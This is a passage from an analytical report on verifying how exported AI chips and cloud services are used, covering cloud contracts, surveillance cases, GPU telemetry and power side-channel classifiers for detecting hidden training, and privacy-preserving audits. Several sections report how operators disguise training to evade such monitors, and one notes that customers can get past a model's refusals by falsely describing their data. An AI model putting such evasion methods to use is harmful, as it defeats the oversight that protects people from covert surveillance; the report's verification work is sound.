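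Israeli officials wanted these terms because they foresaw the kind of pressure that Microsoft later faced. They worried about pressure from employees, shareholders and activists, and about lawsuits in Europe. According to a separate set of documents reported on by +972 Magazine, the Israeli Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws requiring companies to look for human rights violations in their supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

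Another clause, known as the "winking mechanism", applies if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel. The companies reportedly agreed to reveal which country was involved through a coded payment. If they can't legally signal even that, they must pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post. A European investigator who obtained surveillance data under such an order could therefore fail to keep the request secret from the data's owner.

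Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. Google has said that government ministries use its commercial cloud under Nimbus and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept that the contract was not aimed at sensitive, secret or military work involving weapons or intelligence agencies, and that Google would not design or deploy AI for mass surveillance. Amazon declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

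Google's statement and the leaked terms could both be accurate. A ministry may agree to a policy that forbids mass surveillance while its contract prevents Google from cutting off its service for a breach. The statement is harder to reconcile with the Finance Ministry's description, which includes the defence establishment. Google might answer that the military can use a commercial cloud for payroll and email, but outsiders cannot check whether the military also uses it for other things.

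The reported terms cover what Google and Amazon may restrict in much more detail than what they may monitor. Both companies have to measure usage to send bills, so they presumably see roughly what Microsoft saw. But they would have little reason to look for a breach they had no power to stop, and finding one could embarrass them. EFF has urged both companies to do at least as much as Microsoft did, but if the leaked terms are accurate, they would first have to break or renegotiate the contract. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, it moved them from an operator that could cut off its service to one that had reportedly agreed not to.

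An exporter could require cloud operators to keep the right to suspend service to government tenants, which is one of the few checks on repression that can be done with documents alone. Before licensing chips for a cloud region abroad, it could ask to see the operator's contracts with those tenants and refuse the license if they took away that right.

### Can an operator act without reading content?

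Microsoft could have determined within an hour whether the files were recorded calls by opening them, but operators have good reasons not to read customers' files. Their customers include hospitals, banks, newspapers and human rights groups, and an operator that builds tools for reading one customer's files can use them on all the others. Governments could then demand access to the same tools, and repressive governments would be among the first to do so. In a surveillance case, a reviewer who listened to the files would also intrude a second time on the people whose private conversations were recorded.

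Microsoft's decision is the best evidence that an operator can act without opening a customer's files. Microsoft compared its records with specific allegations, warned the ministry, and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Because the ministry had to explain its use, Microsoft did not need to prove what was in the recordings.

Operators could do this routinely. Suppose a police force declares that it transcribes calls only under judicial warrants. If it has 2,000 warrants in force and each target talks for two hours a day, it should be transcribing about 4,000 hours a day. If its bill shows a million hours a day, that is 250 times what the warrants would explain. The operator could ask for an explanation and suspend the service if it didn't get a credible one. It would need to know the number of warrants, which some countries publish, but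 not the targets' names.

An operator could limit false positives by applying the test only to security agencies and their contractors, since a telephone company's customer service centre might also transcribe enormous numbers of calls. The operator should ask the customer about a high bill before suspending service, because police who have just taken over a national emergency line would also exceed their usual volume.

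A comparison of this kind can expose mass surveillance but not targeted surveillance. If the same police force transcribed the calls of 50 journalists for two hours a day each, it would add 100 hours to the 4,000. That is well within normal variation, so the operator would not notice, even if the police later arrested all 50. A domestic court or data protection authority would again have to read the warrants or the transcripts. Such an authority might also be able to test the police's models and data without making them public.

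Berger also asks whether a private company should be making these decisions at all. He thinks cloud companies may be a necessary check, because courts and governments tend to defer to security agencies in wartime. But he warns against cutting off lawful programmes, and asks where a company would draw the line, since a government can also use Word and Excel for surveillance. He suggests clear published policies and perhaps a role for the US government. Government involvement would help with verification, because an operator could report suspicious usage to the authority that licensed its chips, which could then investigate further.

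Berger also expects security agencies to avoid private clouds if companies cut them off too often. If an agency bought its own machines, the cloud operator would no longer see its bills, support requests or network records. Unit 8200 may have had that option from the start. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have cost the unit significantly less than moving its data to Microsoft.

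## Can measurements of the chips show what kind of work they do?

A ministry that rents bare-metal servers and encrypts its files can stop the cloud operator from reading them. But the GPUs still draw current, use memory and give off heat in patterns that depend on the work. In experiments published in 2026, researchers used such patterns to tell training from inference with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 per cent when the work was disguised in the most effective ways.

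These experiments sorted work by the kind of computation, not by purpose. Surveillance is mostly inference, and so is much of what hospitals and banks do with AI, so the measurements are of little use for finding out whose calls a ministry is transcribing. They are most useful for catching a buyer that trains models at a site approved only for inference.

### Why training looks different

Training repeats three steps for each batch of examples. In the forward pass, the GPU runs the model on the batch. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. In the optimiser update, it makes those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass.

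The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) correctly argues that an operator cannot avoid this extra energy use without giving up training. But a verifier can't use the ratio to identify training without knowing how much text the model processed, because a long period of inference can use as much energy as a short period of training.

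Changes in the current over time are a better clue. In each training step, the GPU does dense arithmetic during the forward and backward passes and draws a lot of current. During the update, it spends most of its time moving parameters in and out of memory, and the current drops briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip helped more than anything else in recognising training.

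A second repeating pattern in power use appears when many GPUs train one model together. In each cycle, they stop to exchange results, and all of them wait for the slowest. Power use falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange and then rises again, roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes looking for this pattern in the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

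Inference is usually less regular. A language model uses a burst of arithmetic to process a prompt, but memory mainly limits how fast it generates the answer. A busy service handles requests from many users that start and finish at different moments, so its power use fluctuates irregularly.

However, inference on large batches of stored material can repeat as regularly as training does, as can some programs unrelated to AI. A ministry that transcribed recorded calls in bulk overnight might therefore set off a false alarm for training, but an inspector who followed it up might still learn something important about how the chips were being used.

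### From measurements to a verdict

A verifier can use software to read counters built into the chip, which is called telemetry. It can also measure a physical effect of the computation from outside the chip, such as the current in the power cable, which is called a side channel. In either case, a program called a classifier sorts the measurements into categories.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine counters that NVIDIA's data centre GPUs already provide. Once a second, software records how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. The software doesn't read the model, the prompts or the files.

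The software cuts the record into 30-second windows. For each window, it calculates features such as the average power, how much the power varies and how strongly the pattern repeats. The researchers supplied thousands of windows labelled as training or other work, and the software built 400 decision trees from them. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power is above a certain level, and then classifies the window as training or other work. The share of trees that classify it as training serves as the probability that it is training.

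The verifier then chooses how high the probability must be to raise a flag. A regulator looking for secret training might set a lower threshold than a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its own customers.

A classifier that is accurate on single windows can still raise many false alarms over a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of windows that contained no training. A GPU produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day, so a lawful user could expect about 88 false flags per GPU each day if the errors were spread evenly. A practical monitor therefore needs a rule for combining results from multiple windows.

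Kimpson and colleagues use a rule that accumulates evidence. For each window they estimate p, the share of lawful windows that look at least as much like training, and convert it into a score:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The monitor multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that looks more like training than any of 5,000 lawful examples has a p of about 1/5,001 and a score of about 35.4, so two such windows at the start are enough for an alarm (35.4 × 35.4 ≈ 1,250). An ordinary window with a p of 0.5 scores 0.7 and lowers the product. This rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the large training run that the monitor was meant to detect.

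### How accurate are the classifiers?

Rahman and Tajdari ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, though a table in their paper lists only 16 others. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier correctly classified 98.2 per cent of windows and detected 98.9 per cent of those that contained training. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised, but the classifier could learn from other runs that used the same disguises.

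The researchers also tested the method on unfamiliar hardware. When they built the classifier from recordings of eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, which it had not seen, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate each time. But when they built it from a single consumer model, it often did worse than chance on data centre chips. A verifier would need recordings from a variety of GPUs, but not necessarily from the model at the site.

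Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip by clamping a current probe, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a cable, to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier labeled recordings as training, inference or non-AI work.

The researchers tested the classifier on models whose recordings they had left out when building it, to check that it was not just recognising particular models. It was right 97 per cent of the time, whereas labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 38,000, so a verifier could use cheaper equipment.

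This result is limited because the models in the inference recordings only read text and never wrote any. Kimpson later tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 per cent of windows, but completely missed one disguised training run. A verifier therefore can't assume that a classifier with 97 per cent accuracy in a laboratory will do as well on a customer's workloads.

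### Checking the work against a declaration

If the operator has declared everything it will run, the verifier can compare the chip's electrical current with a recording made during the declared work, instead of trying to recognise training. This requires no examples of forbidden work, and an operator hiding undeclared work has to make it look like the declared work, rather than merely unlike training.

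Kimpson's test, mentioned earlier, used 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. The declared work was a small language model processing prompts and generating answers, plus idle periods. A program scored how much each five-second window differed from the declared work. An alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways that it had no examples of. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

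The low rate of false alarms is less certain than it sounds, because the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is too little data to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. At a site with 35,000 GPUs, even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 4,000 an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate.

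Inspectors would have to watch the reference recording being made to keep the operator from corrupting it, and they should repeat it over several days. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of windows when the chip did the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also run some training themselves to see whether the monitor reacts. In a test, a working monitor flagged all of the known training, but another that had raised no alarms and seemed to be working flagged only 0.17 per cent of it.

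An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs that were not AI. This breadth helps an exporter worried about repression. If a weather service imported GPUs for forecasting and then lent them to the police to transcribe calls, a detector of training should not react, but a check against recordings of the forecasting software might. Kimpson did not test such a case.

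The approach suits a ministry with a few fixed applications better than a public cloud, because the reference recording has to include every declared workload. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recording, the program flagged all prompt reading. A cloud operator whose tenants start new jobs every hour could hardly keep the recording up to date.

### What happens when the operator disguises its work?

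In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to disguise training, then rebuilt the classifier with examples of them. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. When they withheld the examples, it still detected the disguise 95.2 per cent of the time on average.

The exception was an operator that had obtained and studied the classifier. At first, up to 94 per cent of this operator's disguised training escaped detection. After the researchers rebuilt the classifier with examples of similar attacks, it detected 43 to 87 per cent of training disguised in ways not included in those examples. A verifier should therefore keep the classifier secret and have a plan in case it leaks.

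Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training on the H200. For each one, they rebuilt their classifier with examples of the other three. It then detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a separate test for the brief dip in current during the parameter update raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

Averages across disguises are a poor guide to what a verifier would face, because an operator that wants to hide will pick the most effective one. But a training run lasts for weeks, which gives the verifier many chances to detect it. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centre, the best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the monitor caught 87 per cent of the runs over a full day. Most of the rest would have escaped however long the monitoring lasted, because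 evidence against them did not accumulate.

Disguises also use up some of the operator's computing. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In tests on a very small model, the best disguise in the simulated data centre required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

That might deter a company racing to build the most advanced model, but a government with plenty of chips could accept it. If disguising the training of a large model required the same proportion of extra computing, training a national language model in 90 days would take about 3,900 H100s, up from the earlier estimate of about 2,030. That would be 11 per cent of a site with 35,000 GPUs.

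### Whose instrument can the verifier trust?

Telemetry has the lowest overhead of the options. Reading the nine counters doesn't measurably slow the work, and software can collect them from every GPU over a network. More detailed monitoring can slow the work drastically. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method based on an NVIDIA debugging tool that makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

Whoever controls a machine can falsify its telemetry readings. This matters less when a cloud company monitors a tenant on a virtual machine than on a bare machine, where the tenant controls the software that reports the readings. A state agency that owns the whole data centre could replay old readings from lawful inference while the chips do something else. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that in that case their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters and signs the readings.

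An outside probe avoids that problem because it belongs to the verifier. To change the probe's readings, the operator has to change the work itself. But someone has to install the probe and guard it against tampering, which probably means a permanent presence at the site. A state that admits inspectors for two days a year may not agree to that. Both studies that used a current probe monitored only one GPU, so they provide no evidence about how the method works across thousands.

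A single power meter for the whole site would be easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that it would need only two readings a second. In their simulation, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of observations. However, the training run used most of the site's AI power in the main tests and at least a fifth in all of them, whereas a job on a hundred GPUs at a 35,000-GPU site would use about 0.3 per cent. The simulation also relies on a model of how data centres use power, because measurements from real ones are mostly private.

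Electricity use is a better guide to the kind of work a chip does than to the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that one arithmetic operation on an NVIDIA A100 could use from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. The same amount of electricity could therefore power very different amounts of computing.

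Even when the verifier knew the format of the declared work, the researchers could hide extra work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity without raising its total energy use above what honest work might need. From their calculations, they could not rule out as much as 116 per cent, a figure that can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own chips would lower that upper limit to about 34 per cent, but only if the verifier also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips. A power meter therefore can't replace the logs and receipts that a verifier needs to account for all of a site's computing.

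*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted. Its verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if other work is using the chip.

In one test, the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the calculation takes longer. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the difference was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network.

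These tests show how busy a chip is, but not what it is doing. They would suit GPUs that are supposed to be idle, for example after an exporter has suspended a customer. The memory test alone would not stop surveillance on those chips, because it would leave about 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes free, and the parameters of NVIDIA's Parakeet speech model take up only about 1.2. Running puzzles continuously might reveal transcription, since even a small language model slowed the puzzles in the experiments, but it would use power and slow lawful work. Monfared and colleagues do not report rates of false positives or false negatives, so how often a verifier would be wrong is still unknown.

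| Method | What the verifier must trust | Access needed | Burden on the work | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own counters | Whoever controls the machine, or protected hardware | Network connection | None measurable | Servers with eight GPUs |
| Current probe | Its own probe | Each monitored GPU | None | One GPU |
| Power meter for the site | Its own meter | The site's power supply | None | Simulated data centre |
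| Timed puzzles | Nothing at the site | Network connection | Uses power, memory or processing time | Individual GPUs |

### What is this worth against repression?

Suppose an exporter approves a site with 35,000 GPUs for inference only, so that the buyer cannot use it to build its own surveillance models. The verifier has 100 current probes and places them on GPUs chosen at random. If the operator trains the national language model on 2,030 of the GPUs, the chance that at least one probe is on a GPU used for training is:

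1 − (1 − 2,030 ÷ 35,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7 per cent

This works only if the operator can't choose to run the training on GPUs without probes. A verifier could help prevent that by moving the probes without notice, or could use protected telemetry to cover every GPU.

Small training jobs are much harder to catch by sampling. If the operator trained a face-recognition network on a single GPU, the chance that one of the 100 probes was on it would be about 0.3 per cent. The same problem applies when police adapt an existing speech model to a local dialect. Light training of this kind was also the hardest to detect when disguised, both with telemetry and with the current probe.

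An inference-only condition would therefore be reasonably easy to enforce against large training runs, if the buyer accepted the instruments. But the condition would still let the buyer use the approved site to run a surveillance model trained elsewhere.

Chip measurements may be able to distinguish finer categories of work than training and inference. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers telemetry from a computing cluster, labelled by which of ten neural networks had produced it, including image and language models. If a classifier could make such distinctions reliably, a verifier might notice a speech model running at a site whose owner had declared only number-plate reading, and an inspector could then ask the owner to explain it.

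That would help only when the declaration misstated the kind of computation. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included Whisper, a speech-recognition model. If a police force used Whisper to transcribe emergency calls in the morning and journalists' calls in the afternoon, the classifier should label both as inference. If the force had declared call transcription, the current drawn by its chips would match the declaration all day.

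## Can a surveillance model be told apart from a lawful one?

An examiner who could inspect the system itself, and not just measure its chips from outside, would have the model's parameters, training data, prompts and logs. The examiner could seldom tell a surveillance system from a lawful one by the model alone, because a security agency can use the same models as a bank or a social network. The watchlist, the prompts and the list of people who receive the results are much more revealing. The table compares three pairs of systems that do nearly the same work.

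| Evidence | Border gate or protest | Call centre or wiretap archive | Spam filter or dissent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and computation | Same | Same | Same |
| Training data | Same | Telephone speech in both | Same, unless someone trained a special classifier |
| Labels | Same, unless the model also sorts faces by ethnicity | Same | "Advertising" or "criticism of officials" |
| Lists and prompts | Passport photographs or a list of activists | Product names or people's names | A written policy that states what to flag |
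| Source of the material | Gate camera or street camera | A company's own lines or private numbers | One platform's posts or many platforms' |
| Recipients of the output | Border officers or political police | Managers or intelligence analysts | Moderators or a security agency |

### Faces at a border gate and at a protest

The United States uses the same face-matching service for border checks and for identifying people in the street. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks travellers with its Traveler Verification Service. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents can photograph people in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify, which sends the picture to that service, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. An AI inventory entry from the US Department of Homeland Security states that CBP owns and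 operates the matching models and that the app only displays the results to ICE. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, lawmakers told ICE to stop using the app and explain its policies.

Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used these databases while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. The same agency runs the same model in both cases, so an examiner could not tell the two uses apart by inspecting the model or identifying its operator.

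Records made afterwards can show a difference. Four plaintiffs in Maine are suing over the treatment of people who observe immigration agents at work. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that agents routinely collect images of observers' faces and number plates. It also alleges that one agent entered an observer in an investigative database, that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of the entry, and that the same agent made entries on other observers for being "professional protestors". Earlier in the year, the government had told the court that the agents were acting on their own and against policy. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) draws on the court records to describe how ICE's data on a person reaches border screening.

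If the allegations are right, the best evidence of misuse is a database entry and the reason an agent gave for it. The plaintiffs obtained their evidence because a court allowed them to demand documents and question officials. A GPU exporter can't demand the same of a foreign police force unless the contract allows it.

Search logs would be the next best evidence. Suppose a city's police normally run 200 face searches a day, and the log shows 3,000 on the afternoon of a march, nearly all from cameras along the route. The examiner would know that the police had searched the crowd, but would need the watchlist to judge why. A list of 40 people wanted for violent crimes would suggest that the police were looking for suspects, while a list of people who organised last year's marches would suggest that they were tracking political opponents. The examiner should also check when each name was added,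 since the police could have replaced the list before the visit.

A face model's outputs can occasionally be incriminating in themselves. For example, checking whether a traveller matches a passport at a border gate does not require sorting faces by ethnicity.

### Calls to a company and calls between citizens

A call centre and an intelligence agency can download the same speech model, and both need it to work on noisy telephone lines. If either adapts the model, it will train it on recorded calls. Many transcription systems also accept a list of unusual words to recognise, which could help distinguish the two uses. A bank might list its branches and account types, but an operator that listed opposition politicians would need to explain why.

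Call records, which show who rang whom and when, are more useful than anything in the model. In a call centre's archive, every call has one of the company's lines at one end. In an archive of targeted wiretaps, every call should have a number under warrant at one end. In a mass surveillance archive, most calls connect two private numbers, neither under warrant. An examiner could distinguish the three without listening to a call or reading a transcript.

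This check could also catch abuse that comparing volumes misses. If police secretly transcribed 50 journalists' calls, for example, the journalists' numbers would not be on the court's list of warrants. The examiner would need that list and complete call records, and few police forces would show both to a foreign official.

### A spam filter and a dissent filter

Until recently, someone who wanted software to flag a new kind of message had to collect thousands of examples, label them and train a classifier. An examiner could tell from the examples and labels what the classifier was for. Now a general-purpose language model can flag such messages without labeled examples or further training.

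OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download and that judge messages against a written policy supplied with them. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site to find fake reviews. An agency could instead write a policy that flags any message encouraging people to attend a banned demonstration, without changing the model's parameters. The policy would be the only trace of the new purpose, and the agency could delete it before an inspection.

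Some states will still train specialised classifiers. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform OpenAI's policy-reading models, and small classifiers need less compute to run on every message in a country. Training one would leave a labelled dataset for an examiner to find. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset. Its 133,000 items include instructions for a model on how to classify and rank sensitive content, and its 38 categories range from culture and sports to politically controversial subjects. The dataset's purpose is fairly clear, but its user is unknown because nobody has established where it came from. A verifier of exported chips usually knows who the user is but not what the chips are used for.

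Labels can also mislead. Qwen3Guard, a family of moderation models that anyone can download, has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the category as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm, although the name suggests censorship. In practice, the model flags more than this definition covers. *TWGuard* (2026) reports a test on Taiwanese prompts in which Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them on political subjects. One was a request for a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

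An examiner should therefore test what the system does as well as read its labels. One test would use 500 announcements of football matches and 500 of demonstrations, worded as similarly as possible. If the system flagged 2 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, the political subject would be the likely cause. The result would apply only to the prompt loaded that day, so the examiner would also need to see earlier prompts in a log that the operator couldn't edit.

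### What companies have caught from prompts

Prompts can reveal a customer's purpose to the company that hosts the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) gives several examples from banned ChatGPT accounts. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan platforms such as X and Facebook for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by people classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related.

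In both cases, OpenAI caught a user preparing paperwork. Neither user asked the model to carry out the surveillance, and OpenAI could not establish whether any agency had used the tools.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more revealing case, also involving office work. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on a campaign to harass and silence critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and investigators found online activity that matched some of the details. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) also draws on operators' internal reporting, from Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

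The same account shows that a refusal may achieve little. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also described monitoring and profiling with AI models, mostly Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but a competent agency would run models locally to keep its prompts away from outside companies.

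Some requests look innocent even to a company that can read them, because a journalist might make the same ones. One user banned by OpenAI asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and another wanted daily summaries of breaking news relevant to China, including on the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. OpenAI calls its cases a limited snapshot, consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. It doesn't estimate how many similar accounts it missed.

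A customer may also be able to get past a model's refusals just by describing the data falsely. In a memo about a rival's contract with the US military, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether the data it analyses came from citizens or foreigners, or whether customers supplied it with consent. The memo is quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

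An OpenAI researcher defended the contract in a personal post, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), arguing that safeguards need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance because of its scale. If a filter had a 1 per cent chance of catching each request, independently of the others, it would have a more than 99.99 per cent chance of catching at least one in 1,000. But a surveillance system sends the same prompt repeatedly with different messages attached, so a filter that misses it once will probably keep missing it. Scale also does not help protect the 50 journalists, whose calls might generate only a few dozen requests a day.

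The post acknowledges a related difficulty. If a tax agency's leaders ordered AI agents to audit their political enemies, each agent would receive one ordinary-looking case and might have no way to know why its target had been chosen. The company hosting the agents could look for a pattern across all the cases only if it knew the targets' names and politics, and collecting that information would also be a form of surveillance.

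### When most accusations are wrong

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 tenants, 20 of them abusive, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of abusers and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else:

True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19

False alarms: 9,980 × 0.03 ≈ 299

Share of flags that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 299) ≈ 6 per cent

The detector misses only one abuser, but about 94 of every 100 tenants it flags are innocent. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.19 per cent. If the test is repeated monthly and its mistakes fall on different tenants each time, after 12 rounds it would have flagged about 31 per cent of the lawful tenants, or roughly 3,000, at least once.

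These rates are also optimistic. Researchers have measured error rates for detectors of particular kinds of computation, but whether a tenant's use is abusive depends on law and circumstance, and nobody has a large labelled set of abusive and lawful tenants to test a detector on.

Before the test, the odds that a given tenant is abusive are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 3, or about 32, which brings them to roughly 1 to 16. A second check that catches 90 per cent of abusers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of others would multiply them by another nine, to about 1 to 1.75. The second check improves the odds this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. A bill for a million hours of transcription adds little to a high reading on the GPUs, because both measure the same activity.

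Vetting helps by singling out, before the test, a group of tenants in which abusers are more common. Suppose it identifies 200 tenants as security agencies or their contractors, and 18 of the 20 abusers are among them.

| Search | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 tenants | 19 | 299 | 6% |
| All tenants, followed by a second, independent check | 17 | 30 | 36% |
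| The 200 security tenants only | 17 | 5 | 76% |
| The 200 security tenants, if the detector wrongly flags 30% of lawful ones | 17 | 55 | 24% |

The last row is probably more accurate than the one above it, because a detector that rarely mistakes a games studio for a secret police force may often mistake an ordinary police force for one. The narrower search also misses the two abusers outside the group, who may have used software companies as cover to avoid such a search. Even so, the operator would have about 72 tenants to investigate instead of 318, and it could ask a police force for its warrant statistics, a request it could not reasonably make of every hospital and bank.

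OpenAI uses a similar sequence to moderate content. Small, fast classifiers pick out material that might break a rule, and a slower reasoning model then checks it against the written policy. In some recent launches, this reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of total compute. A cloud operator could run the slower step for a few dozen tenants, but it would first need permission to read their prompts.

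The false alarms would fall disproportionately on organisations with legitimate reasons to process political content. A rights group might collect posts by dissidents, transcribe interviews with former prisoners and use face recognition to identify police officers in videos of beatings. A newsroom covering an election would send political messages to a language model all day. A detector that reacts to political content would rate both as more suspicious than a police force matching number plates. An operator that suspended every flagged account could cut off the people the rule was meant to protect.

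### Examining work without exposing it

Police forces have good reasons to withhold watchlists and transcripts from foreign inspectors, and companies want to protect their models. Several techniques would let an examiner check particular facts without seeing the underlying material.

Confidential computing lets two parties who distrust each other work together inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret questions from outside organisations. Google did not want to hand over the model, and the evaluators did not want Google to learn the questions.

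One party starts the enclave, and both check a signed statement of the software inside it. Each party then uploads its secret material and code. Each can redact sensitive parts of its code, provided a tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. The program runs once both parties approve it, and it releases only the result they agreed on.

The technique proves that a known program processed the uploaded material and produced a particular answer. In a test on a single H100, it added less than 5 per cent to the computing required, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the hardware. The test did not fully follow its design, because some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that the evaluators could inspect, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement about the software.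 The evaluators accepted both compromises, but an exporter should be more reluctant to accept them from an interior ministry.

An enclave could check wiretaps against warrants. A court would upload the telephone numbers under warrant, and the police would upload the call records from their transcription system. An agreed program would count the calls in which neither number was on the court's list and release only that total. Trask and colleagues did not test such a program, but it would be far simpler than a language model. The police could leave out calls they tapped without a warrant, such as those of journalists, so the examiner should compare the total length of the uploaded calls with the operator's bill. If the bill showed 4,100 hours and the records covered 4,000, someone would have to account for the other 100.

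The enclave's location would matter, because physical access to the server can defeat these protections. The exporter should not let the police keep the machine in their own building, and the court might object to keeping it in the exporter's. A rights group should be even more careful about using an enclave to count how many of its members are on a police watchlist, because if the protections failed, the police would get its membership list.

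Answering one agreed question about a data centre is much easier than checking everything it does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that enclaves can't yet verify workloads in detail unless someone sees the customer's code or data. It also reports that existing GPU enclaves don't support work spread across several GPUs, although NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will.

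*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of a declared job, using information from the operator. If the results agree, the declaration was accurate for that part, so a ministry that had truthfully declared face matching would pass. The trusted centre could report only "correct" or "incorrect", or answer an agreed question such as what type of model the operator used. Repeating 1 per cent of the work would take roughly 1 per cent of the original computing, but the two governments would first have to build or choose the trusted centre, and the operator would have to give it access to code. The paper acknowledges that a government might regard this information as one of its most sensitive secrets.

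If hardware issued a receipt for each job, nobody would need to repeat the jobs, but someone would still have to turn those low-level records into an answer to the verifier's question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says the device would have to do this automatically to keep the data private, and suggests that an AI agent might one day represent the verifier inside the device. Such an agent could read a watchlist and a log of searches without disclosing them to anyone, but it would have only the information the police had recorded.

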